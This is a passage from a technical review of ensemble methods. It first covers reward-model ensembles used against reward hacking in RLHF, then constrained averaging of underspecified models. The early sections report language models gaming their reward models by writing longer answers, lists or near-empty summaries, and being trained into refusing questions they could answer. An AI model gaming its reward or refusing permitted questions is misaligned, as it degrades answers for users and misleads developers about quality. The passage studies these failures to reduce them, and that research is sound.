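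The mean still selects A, because the offset raises both answers equally. The minimum now selects B, because the second model's score is always lower and so determines the choice. The median and any rule that penalises disagreement have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small penalty during training, proportional to $\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. This keeps the scores for every prompt centred near zero. The reward models for factual summaries didn't need the penalty, because they were trained on labels for single examples instead of comparisons.

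Eisenstein and colleagues then compared four ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The mean weights all members equally, and the median ignores extreme scores. The other two are conservative: the mean minus the standard deviation, which is lower when members disagree, and the minimum. The table gives results for best-of-n selection from 64 Reddit summaries or 32 replies, using ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the starting model.

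| Combination | Reddit, 220 million weights | Reddit, 3 billion weights | Replies, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| One reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

All four combinations beat a typical single reward model. The conservative ones were slightly better for the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, perhaps because those models' scores varied more. The plain mean was best for the largest reward models.

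### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

What made the members differ often mattered more than the formula for combining their scores. Averaging the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs, each with 3 billion weights, gave a win rate of 90.0% on the Reddit prompts, compared with 87.3% for five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. For replies, the figures were 81.6% and 80.5%.

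RLHF can move the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does, and the gap could be much larger with RLHF. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for helpful replies after training against the smallest reward models, using the mean to combine them. A lower $\lambda$ allows more optimisation.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
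|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the single reward model and both kinds of ensemble did about equally well. With a weak one, training against a single reward model made the replies much worse, and an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed gave little protection. With different pretraining seeds, the replies also got worse eventually, but much less. The choice of ensemble mattered less when the reward models were larger. With 3 billion weights, both kinds of ensemble were still improving at a penalty of 0.01, where they scored 2.56 and 2.65, compared with 2.25 for a single reward model.

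These scores may be too generous, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, to compare the answers. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking after RLHF than the larger reward model's scores did. In best-of-n selection, they showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds on Reddit summaries but not on replies.

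Pretraining several models from scratch is also expensive. Most developers start from one existing model, so they can only vary what happens afterwards.

### Errors that every member shared

For factual summaries, ensembles improved only slightly on single reward models, and it made little difference which seed varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy of writing very little. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so they had fewer facts to get wrong.

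They found similar problems in the other tasks by reading the answers and measuring what had changed. When the team trained against an ensemble, Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. About half of the helpful replies became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. Training against individual members of the ensemble caused the same changes, though some members led to fewer lists.

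We can see why no combination of scores corrects such errors by splitting each member's score into three parts:

$$r_m(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + s(x,y) + d_m(x,y), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m(x,y) = 0$$

Member $m$'s score is $r^* + s + d_m$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $s$ is the members' average error and $d_m$ is the member's remaining error. The mean score is $r^* + s$. Disagreement between members depends only on the $d_m$, so subtracting a multiple of it from the mean can't correct for $s$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about searching for high scores.

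Penalising disagreement can even favour an error that the reward models share. Suppose five reward models all score an unhelpful list, whose true reward is 0, between 1.9 and 2.1, and a useful paragraph, whose true reward is 1, between 0.7 and 1.3. All four combinations rank the list higher. The conservative ones lower the list's score less than the paragraph's, because the models' scores for the list are closer together.

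Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to how reward models extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but RLHF can push the language model's answers far beyond it. If all the members have learned that slightly longer summaries are better, they may give high scores to summaries far longer than any in their training data.

The preference data can also mislead every member by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study answers that appear rarely in preference data. Under the usual model of preferences, an answer whose true reward is 1 lower than another's still wins a single comparison 27% of the time. If the worse answer wins and the data contain only that comparison, every reward model trained on them gets the same misleading label, whatever its seed. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that one such comparison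 can mislead several common methods that train a language model directly on preferences. They also show that keeping the language model close to its starting point isn't enough to prevent this.

### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion at about the same time. They trained ensembles of five reward models that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores, using the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

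In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither conservative combination led to overoptimisation. Taking the mean did so only when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In RLHF, the conservative combinations reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, which made performance considerably worse.

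The two studies differ most in where the labels came from. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human raters for the Reddit and dialogue tasks. Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights, both to label the training pairs and to measure final quality. If the gold model scored lists too highly and the smaller models learned to do the same, this would count as success. The label noise was also random, so it made the members less reliable but did not push them all towards longer answers, as a habit shared by many human raters might. Their experiment therefore mostly tests whether ensembles protect against errors in imitating the gold model, which are more likely to differ between members.

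The amount of optimisation also differed. Coste and colleagues ran RLHF for 3,000 steps and tracked quality along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on the Reddit and dialogue tasks, roughly until the language model stopped changing, and then looked for specific faults in its answers that a score from another reward model might not have revealed.

The studies also disagree about conservative combinations, perhaps partly because their reward models differ in size. Most of Coste and colleagues' main results used reward models with only 44 million weights, a fifth of the size of Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest. Small models and noisy labels both make it more likely that one member gives an answer far too high a score, an error that a conservative combination can correct. Coste and colleagues saw this in their noisy-label runs, where optimising the mean increased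 the variance between members by about 2.5 times, while adding a variance penalty limited the increase to about 20%.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute because its three small output layers share one network. The ensemble reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model.

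Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the weights of several reward models into one network, as model soups do for classifiers. They fine-tune the same pre-trained model several times, varying the order of the data, the training settings and the checkpoint from which each run starts. On Reddit summaries, a language model trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more reward models improved the summaries and delayed the collapse in quality but didn't prevent it.

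The paper uses a simplified theory to compare how much influence a feature keeps under weight averaging and prediction averaging. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns to use feature $j$. When many models are averaged, the feature's influence is proportional to $p_j$ under prediction averaging and to $p_j^2$ under weight averaging in a two-layer model. A feature that only one run in ten learns therefore keeps 10% of its influence under prediction averaging and 1% under weight averaging.

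This helps with wrong labels, because different runs tend to memorise them in different ways. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong ones than the prediction average did. But a feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full influence under both methods. If that feature is length, the averaged reward model will still favour long answers. In a passage that Roger Montti quotes in *Search Engine Journal*, Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that weight averaging doesn't remove every bias in the preference data.

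Like a model soup, a weight-averaged reward model needs members from the same pretraining run, so it can't use the pretraining differences that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles. The 79.4% figure may also hide shared errors, because Ramé and colleagues used the same kind of AI labeller to produce the training preferences and judge the final summaries.

They also ranked individual reward models by accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar language models. In one of their best-of-n experiments, the second-ranked model selected better summaries than the first. Even accuracy on shifted data was therefore an unreliable guide to choosing a single reward model to optimise against instead of an average.

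### Work from 2026

More recent methods have reduced reward hacking further, but none has been shown to remove errors that all the members share. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of one network into eight "experts", train them together on preference data and merge them into a single reward model. The merged model generally led to better answers than ensembles of four reward models or a weight average of three when four or six experts were active for each token, plus one that was always active. Answer quality still fell after reaching a peak. Fu and Xue point out that ensembles and weight averages remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases, but the experts in *UMM-RM* also start as copies and are trained on the same data. The large reward model used to measure quality was trained on those data too, so it might miss the same errors.

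Averaging has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimising a reward model carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on the starting model's answers, and derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. But the average can approach the true reward only if the members have no shared error.

Using general-purpose language models as evaluators instead of reward models doesn't avoid the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using the combined judgements of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually fell in the same way. The language model had learned forms of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

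Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes evaluators that wrongly rate a whole class of correct answers as doubtful. The model trained on their judgements learns to refuse the corresponding questions, even when it could answer them correctly. Using a jury of evaluators does not remove the refusals if the evaluators share the same error.

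Developers can try to correct a shared error directly, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can create another one. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

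Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the answers that the language model writes after optimisation. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, expressed confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it.

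## When does averaging only the models that meet a requirement work?

Averaging only the models that meet a requirement works under four conditions: the requirement must separate good behaviour from bad, some of the equally accurate models must meet it, their average must also meet it, and those models must still make different mistakes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* suggests this restriction in one sentence but does not settle how to choose or impose the requirement.

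### Restricting the posterior

Let $\mathcal{G}$ again be the set of models that meet the requirement. Constrained averaging removes every other model from the posterior and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{G}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[f_w \in \mathcal{G}]\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}{P(\mathcal{G} \mid \mathcal{D})}, \qquad P(\mathcal{G} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \int_{f_w \in \mathcal{G}} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

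The indicator $\mathbb{1}[f_w \in \mathcal{G}]$ is 1 if the model with weights $w$ meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Applying it to a deep ensemble means dropping the members that fail and averaging the others equally.

The rescaling produces an average even if $P(\mathcal{G} \mid \mathcal{D})$ is one in a million, and a probability that low may mean that the compliant models fit the data badly. D'Amour and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the tied models, so every model they keep is in $\mathcal{F}^* \cap \mathcal{G}$ and is both accurate and compliant.

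A softer version reduces the weight of a model according to how badly it violates the requirement. If $\phi(w) \ge 0$ measures the violation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, then

$$p_\lambda(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, e^{-\lambda \phi(w)}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary posterior, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the restricted one. In the sheep and camel example, the three background networks have a violation of 1 and the two shape networks have a violation of 0. The weighted average scores as follows on the photographs with reversed backgrounds:

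| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of a background network, relative to a shape network | Probability of the correct label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.825 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the background networks. The two remaining shape networks have log losses of 0.05 and 0.36, and averaging their predictions gives a loss only 0.01 below their mean of 0.20. The better network alone would still have a lower loss than the averaged prediction. Constrained averaging is useful when the requirement can rule out the background networks but cannot identify the better shape network.

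A penalty of 3 is enough here because the five networks start with equal weight. In a true posterior, a tiny difference in training loss can favour one tied network by a factor of $e^{50}$. If that network fails the requirement, a soft penalty must exceed 50 to outweigh this advantage, whereas a hard restriction excludes the network however well it fits.

### A requirement that separates good models from bad

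A requirement helps only if models that behave badly tend to fail it. Suppose we required the sheep and camel networks to give the same answer when a photograph is mirrored. All five might pass, and the average would be as bad as before.

The requirement doesn't have to be perfect, though. When 60% of training runs produce a background network, an average of five networks is right only 32% of the time on reversed photographs. Suppose a test passes every shape network and a quarter of the background networks. Shape networks then make up 73% of the survivors, and an average of five survivors is right 87% of the time, rising to about 99% with 25 survivors. At this 60% rate, any test that passes all the shape networks and rejects more than a third of the background ones leaves shape networks in the majority, so adding members helps.

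It is harder to know whether a test measures the right behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues adapted 100 BERT models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' accuracy on one standard test set was between 83.4% and 84.4%. The team then ran several stress tests, including one with added spelling mistakes and one called HANS, in which sharing many words is no longer a sign that one sentence follows from the other, as it usually is.

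Across the 100 models, accuracy on two versions of the spelling test had a correlation of 0.8, but the correlation between accuracy on the spelling tests and accuracy on HANS was about zero. Keeping only the models that cope well with spelling mistakes would therefore have done almost nothing to reduce reliance on shared words.

### Tied models that meet the requirement

If the failure comes from underspecification, some of the equally accurate models meet the requirement, and requiring models to meet it should not reduce accuracy on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues tested a version of this with networks that predict acute kidney injury. Every six hours, each network estimates a hospital patient's risk of developing it in the next 48 hours. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

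In these records the time of day is a possible shortcut. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most creatinine tests are routine and take place before noon, while later ones are more often for patients who need close monitoring. The rate of kidney injury was about the same at all hours, between 2.2% and 2.4%, but when a patient had a creatinine test, it was 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after. A network can therefore use the hour of a test as a sign that someone was worried about the patient.

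The team trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. For predictions between midnight and 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst networks grew from 1.2 to 2.0 points on a scale that combines precision and recall. So the networks relied on hospital routine to different degrees.

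Finally, D'Amour and colleagues trained a network without the timestamp. It scored 36.8 on familiar data, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the networks that had it, so removing the timestamp did not reduce performance. However, an extra output layer could still predict the time of day from the network's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the record carry the same information. Removing an input therefore doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the information it carried. They call the experiment preliminary, and it is stronger evidence that the requirement didn't reduce performance than that the new network met it.

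Structural failure is different because every compliant model is less accurate on familiar data. The cost of the requirement for a single model is

$$\Delta = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{G}} R_P(f) \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f)$$

In an underspecified failure, the loss $\Delta$ is at most the tolerance $\epsilon$. In a structural failure, $\Delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and no method of searching among the compliant models can avoid this loss. Averaging the compliant models may recover some of it, but averaging would usually improve the unrestricted models too.

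Whether meeting the requirement is worth the lost accuracy depends on where people will use the model. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier that relies on surgical ink is 90% accurate in clinics that mark lesions and 70% accurate in clinics that don't, while one that ignores ink is 85% accurate in both. The second is more accurate overall only if more than a quarter of patients go to clinics that don't mark lesions.

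### Which requirements survive averaging

An average of models can violate a requirement that every one of the models meets. The average is guaranteed to meet the requirement if the set of prediction functions that meet it is convex, meaning that any average of functions in the set is also in the set. The table applies this test to averages of predicted probabilities.

| Requirement that every member meets | Must the average meet it? |
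|---|---|
| Changing the background moves the predicted probability by at most $\delta$ | Yes |
| The predicted risk never falls when creatinine rises | Yes |
| Log loss within a group is at most $c$ | Yes |
| The mean predicted probability differs between two groups by at most $k$ | Yes |
| Changing the background never changes the predicted label | No |
| Accuracy within a group is at least $a$ | No |
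| Recall differs between two groups by at most $k$ | No |
| The probabilities are calibrated | No |

The proofs for the first three are short. Let $\bar f$ be the average of $f_1, \dots, f_M$, and let $T(x)$ be the photograph $x$ with a different background. The change in the average is the mean of the members' changes, so

$$\big|\bar f(T(x)) - \bar f(x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big|f_m(T(x)) - f_m(x)\big| \;\le\; \delta$$

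Exact invariance is the case $\delta = 0$. For monotonicity, let $x'$ be the same patient record as $x$ with a higher creatinine level. Then

$$\bar f(x') - \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x') - f_m(x)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

because no term in the sum is negative. For the log loss $L_g$ within a group $g$, the Jensen bound gives

$$L_g(\bar f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_g(f_m) \;\le\; c$$

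If every model in an ensemble meets a limit on the difference in mean predicted probability between two groups, the ensemble also meets it, because its mean in each group is the average of the models' means.

Averaging preserves requirements on labels less reliably, because a label depends on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Suppose changing the background lowers one member's probability of "sheep" from 0.9 to 0.55 and another's from 0.4 to 0.1. Neither member's label changes, but their average probability falls from 0.65 to 0.325, so the ensemble's label changes from "sheep" to "camel".

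A minimum accuracy can fail completely. Suppose a group consists of three equally common inputs with two possible labels, and three members give the correct labels these probabilities:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Member B | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Member C | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 67% |
| Average probability | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0% |
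| Majority vote | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

Every member is right on two of the three inputs, but the average is wrong on all three. A vote is right on all three because it ignores the members' confidence. These members also satisfy Theisen and colleagues' competence condition, so the minimum-recall guarantee that Rystrøm and colleagues derive from it covers voting but not averaging probabilities.

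Averaging calibrated models can produce a model that is not calibrated. For example, two independent symptoms might each occur in half of patients, with the disease affecting everyone who has both symptoms, half of those who have only one, and no one who has neither. One model uses only the first symptom and the other uses only the second. Each correctly gives a probability of 0.75 when its symptom is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so both are calibrated. Their average is also 0.75 for patients with both symptoms, all of whom have the disease, and 0.25 for patients with neither, none of whom have it.

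The average is underconfident because it doesn't combine the two pieces of evidence. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining Probability Forecasts* that this is a general problem with averaging calibrated forecasts that differ. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should therefore adjust them after averaging.

Even if every model meets a limit on the recall gap between groups, their average can exceed it, because some groups benefit more from averaging than others, as both Ko and colleagues and Schweighofer and colleagues found. Rystrøm and colleagues bound how much the gap can grow when a competent ensemble votes. If every member's gap is at most $k$ and the disagreement-error ratio is at most 1 in every group, the vote's gap is at most $k$ plus the product of the ratio and the highest miss rate of any group. With a gap of 2 points, a miss rate of 30% and a ratio of 0.5,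 the bound is 17 points. They describe the bound as pessimistic.

### Disagreement among the survivors

Averaging the models that meet the requirement helps only to the extent that their predictions still differ. The variance of the predictions is 0.016 for the two shape networks, compared with 0.13 for all five networks. Much of the original variance came from differences between the background and shape networks, which disappeared when the background networks were removed. A strict requirement may leave models so similar that averaging them works no better than using one of them.

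Models that meet the requirement can also be similar for reasons unrelated to it. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on gender stereotypes, BERT models from the same pretraining run tended to have similarly strong or weak gender associations, especially on the pronoun task. If an engineer kept the 10 models with the weakest associations, most might come from one pretraining run and share its other weaknesses. The engineer could reduce this risk by setting a maximum association strength and choosing models within that limit from several pretraining runs.

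The kidney networks did make different individual mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues compared two with the same design but different seeds. When they moved records from the early morning to the afternoon and removed the less relevant blood tests, one network withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but they had only 423 of these in common. Averaging the networks could prevent some of the withdrawals, because the other network would often still predict a high risk.

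### Rejecting trained models

The simplest way to impose a requirement is to train many models and keep those that pass. If a fraction $q$ pass, getting $M$ passing models takes $M/q$ training runs on average. If one in ten passes, getting five takes 50 runs on average, but a 95% chance of getting five takes about 90.

This can be practical if only the last stage of training has to be repeated, but not if only one run in a million meets the requirement. It also requires an accurate test. If one model in ten meets the requirement and the test wrongly passes 5% of the others, about 31% of the models that pass will not meet it.

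### Penalties during training

A penalty directs training towards compliant models, so five members take only about five runs. The usual objective adds the mean violation to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(f, x'_j)$$

The first sum uses the labelled training examples. The second can use unlabelled ones, written $x'_j$, if measuring a violation doesn't require the correct label.

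Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a model for basing its predictions on the wrong parts of an input. For example, $\phi$ can be the size of the gradient of the prediction with respect to the background pixels. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when those pixels change slightly, so a model that ignores them has a penalty of zero.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $s$ be a score for the animal's shape and $g$ a score for the background, and let the prediction be $as + bg$. Suppose $s$ and $g$ are always equal in training. The prediction is then $(a+b)s$, so the data determine only the sum $a + b$ and leave $b$ underspecified. The prediction's gradient with respect to $g$ is $b$, and adding a penalty of $\lambda b^2$ makes the best value of $b$ zero for any positive $\lambda$, however small, without raising the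 training loss.

Now suppose the background carries extra information, so that the best training loss is at $b = b_0$ and moving away from it adds $c(b - b_0)^2$. Minimising this together with the penalty gives

$$b = \frac{c}{c + \lambda}\,b_0, \qquad \text{extra training loss} = c\,b_0^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{c+\lambda}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = c$, the model relies on the background half as much and loses a quarter of the performance it would lose by ignoring the background completely. With $\lambda = 9c$, its reliance falls to a tenth and it loses 81% of that amount. This is a structural failure, and changing the penalty only moves the model along the trade-off between performance and reliance on the background.

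A gradient penalty requires someone to mark the background in each image. It also measures only the network's response to small changes, so a network might ignore slight changes to the sand but still respond when grass replaces it. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar and colleagues, 2021) and *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch and colleagues, 2021) instead penalise a statistical dependence between a labelled shortcut and what the model computes. With any penalty, the trained models still need testing, because a low penalty on the training images doesn't guarantee compliance elsewhere.

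### Priors and posterior constraints

In a Bayesian average, a requirement can be part of the prior. The priors that Izmailov and colleagues designed for dead pixels do this for one specific weakness. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a more general method. The user specifies a region of inputs and the outputs that are allowed or forbidden there. The method draws inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from the region and multiplies the ordinary prior by a score for the network's output at each one:

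$$p_{\mathcal{C}}(w) \propto p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_g\big(f_w(x_t) \mid x_t\big)$$

If the requirement forbids certain outputs, the score can be close to $e^{-\gamma}$ for a forbidden output and close to 1 for any other, where $\gamma$ sets the strictness. With $\gamma = 2$, a network that gives forbidden outputs at three of the sampled inputs has its prior weight divided by about 400.

In a simple test with one input and one output, Yang and colleagues required the output to be between 2.5 and 3 whenever the input was between −0.3 and 0.3. In that region, the constrained Bayesian average's predictions stayed within the required range and became much more certain. Elsewhere, it was as uncertain as the ordinary average. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to clinical decisions, credit scoring and predictions of reoffending.

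This prior makes violations unlikely but not impossible, and it checks for them only at the sampled inputs. When a user needs zero violations, Yang and colleagues suggest drawing networks from the constrained posterior and rejecting any that still violate the requirement. This is practical because few do, whereas drawing from the ordinary posterior would mean rejecting many more.

The mean of the predictions can also violate a requirement that every model meets. Suppose a robot must steer around an obstacle, so only sharp left or right turns are allowed. If half the networks predict a left turn and half predict a right turn, the combined distribution of predictions contains only allowed turns, but a robot that acts on the mean steers straight into the obstacle.

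Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, build a prior from any violation that can be written as a loss $\phi$, such as the background gradient or a breach of a law of physics. On $k$ unlabelled inputs, each setting of the weights has its prior density multiplied by

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\phi(f_w, x'_j)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the prior stricter. With $\tau = 1$ and a violation of 0.5 on each of 400 images, this factor is $e^{-50}$, which is strong enough to cancel the likelihood ratio of $e^{50}$ discussed earlier. They approximate the resulting distribution with a single Gaussian and use that as the prior. A single Gaussian may cover only one family of compliant networks, which could reduce the disagreement that averaging needs.

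Another approach leaves the prior alone and constrains the posterior, as Zhu, Chen and Xing (2014) do with a method called posterior regularisation. In its simplest form, it looks for the distribution $q$ that is closest to the ordinary posterior while keeping the average violation below a limit $c$:

$$\min_q\; \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[\phi(w)] \le c$$

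If the average violation under the ordinary posterior exceeds the limit, the solution is the same soft version as before, $q(w) \propto p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,e^{-\lambda\phi(w)}$, with $\lambda$ just large enough to meet the limit. For the five sheep and camel networks, a limit of 0.1 gives $\lambda \approx 2.6$. The background networks then keep 10% of the total weight, and the average gives the correct label a probability of 0.75. Because the limit applies to the average violation, individual networks can still violate the requirement badly.

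Sam and colleagues prefer a prior because they calculate violations only while learning it, not for every network they draw from the posterior. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (2022) argues for constraining the posterior instead, because the method can automatically adjust a separate penalty for each piece of knowledge. The prior seems more convenient for averaging many networks, and the posterior constraint for someone who can say how much violation is acceptable but doesn't know what penalty would achieve it.

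### Direct tests

Few experiments compare constrained averaging with both a plain average and a single constrained model. The closest is by Rystrøm and colleagues, who built ensembles for three collections of medical images. Each ensemble had 21 members that shared a fixed pretrained network but had separate output layers. The researchers trained each member on a different part of the data, adjusted it on the part it had not seen until it met a fairness requirement, and then combined the members' predictions by majority vote.

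The next table compares these ensembles with a single network that they adjusted in a similar way. A lower violation is better.

| | Accuracy, one constrained network | Accuracy, constrained ensemble | Violation, one constrained network | Violation, constrained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (FairVLMed) | 65.7% | 66.5% | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | 62.3% | 64.2% | 0.048 | 0.057 |
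| Skin cancer (HAM10000) | 67.9% | 70.7% | 0.082 | 0.067 |

The ensemble was more accurate on all three collections, but it also violated the requirement more on Fitzpatrick17k. Averaging may not explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the ensemble can also train on more data than a single network. Both must set aside data to check the requirement, but each ensemble member sets aside a different part, so together the members train on all of it.

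Rystrøm and colleagues compared the constrained ensemble with plain ones by requiring a minimum recall in every group and recording the best accuracy each method could reach. They averaged this accuracy over required recalls from 50% to 100%. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had only 60 positive cases, the constrained ensemble averaged 67.7%. A plain ensemble averaged 57.0%, or 58.9% with separate thresholds for each group. On HAM10000, the constrained ensemble averaged 71.1%, and the two plain versions averaged 69.8% and 69.2%.

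The team adjusted the plain ensemble's decision threshold after the vote to reach the required recall. The comparison therefore suggests that imposing the requirement on each member before the vote works better than adjusting the threshold afterward, at least when a group has very few examples. With the glaucoma images, where the requirement was a small recall gap, the constrained ensemble reduced the gap from 6 points to under 5 but was less accurate than plain ensembles by under one point.

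Sam and colleagues report that their priors reduced violations and improved predictions on many datasets, compared with Bayesian averages that used standard priors. This is some evidence that constrained averaging works better than plain averaging, but it doesn't show whether one constrained network would have done as well.

Rystrøm and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same collections, so their results provide little evidence about distribution shift, the situation D'Amour and colleagues had in mind. A more direct test could be to take the fifty ResNet-50 networks, keep those that pass a requirement on one set of altered images, and then, on another set, compare their average with one of them alone and with the average of all fifty.

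## How can suitable models be found when the requirement cannot be written down?

Sometimes the requirement cannot be stated because nobody knows which misleading cues the models rely on. Labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used can then replace the written requirement. A few hundred can identify a good model if the candidates differ widely in performance, but not if they perform almost equally well. If every candidate relies on the same shortcut, the engineer has to train different models before choosing one.

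### Validation scores

Ordinary validation is a poor way to choose between models, even very simple ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes an experiment with polygenic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so researchers sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure by picking different variants from the clusters.

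The 1,000 predictors had similar errors on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Their errors varied far more on people from a "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). The variants chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on the British data but no better on the other group.

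With a correlation of 0.135, choosing a predictor by its validation score is only slightly better than picking at random. If the scores are jointly normal, the predictor with the best British score would be about 0.45 standard deviations better than average on the non-British data, ahead of about two thirds of the others. The best predictor on that data would be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average.

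The image classifiers gave similar results. For both the ResNet-50 and BiT networks, the confidence intervals for the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on each type of corruption all included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could also be chance, and 0.47 for BiT, which probably was not. So ordinary accuracy sometimes predicts accuracy in a new setting, but an engineer can't tell when without data from that setting.

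### Choosing with labelled examples

The engineer can label $n$ images from the new setting and keep the network that scores best on them. For a network with true accuracy $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.3 points on pixelated images, where the fifty ResNet-50 networks had a spread of 2.4 points, and 1.4 points on ObjectNet, where the spread was only 0.2 points.

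Let $\tau$ be the spread of the true accuracies. If everything is normally distributed and the networks' sampling errors are independent, the chosen network's expected lead over the average one is

$$2.25 \times \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

where 2.25 is again the expected lead of the best of 50, in standard deviations.

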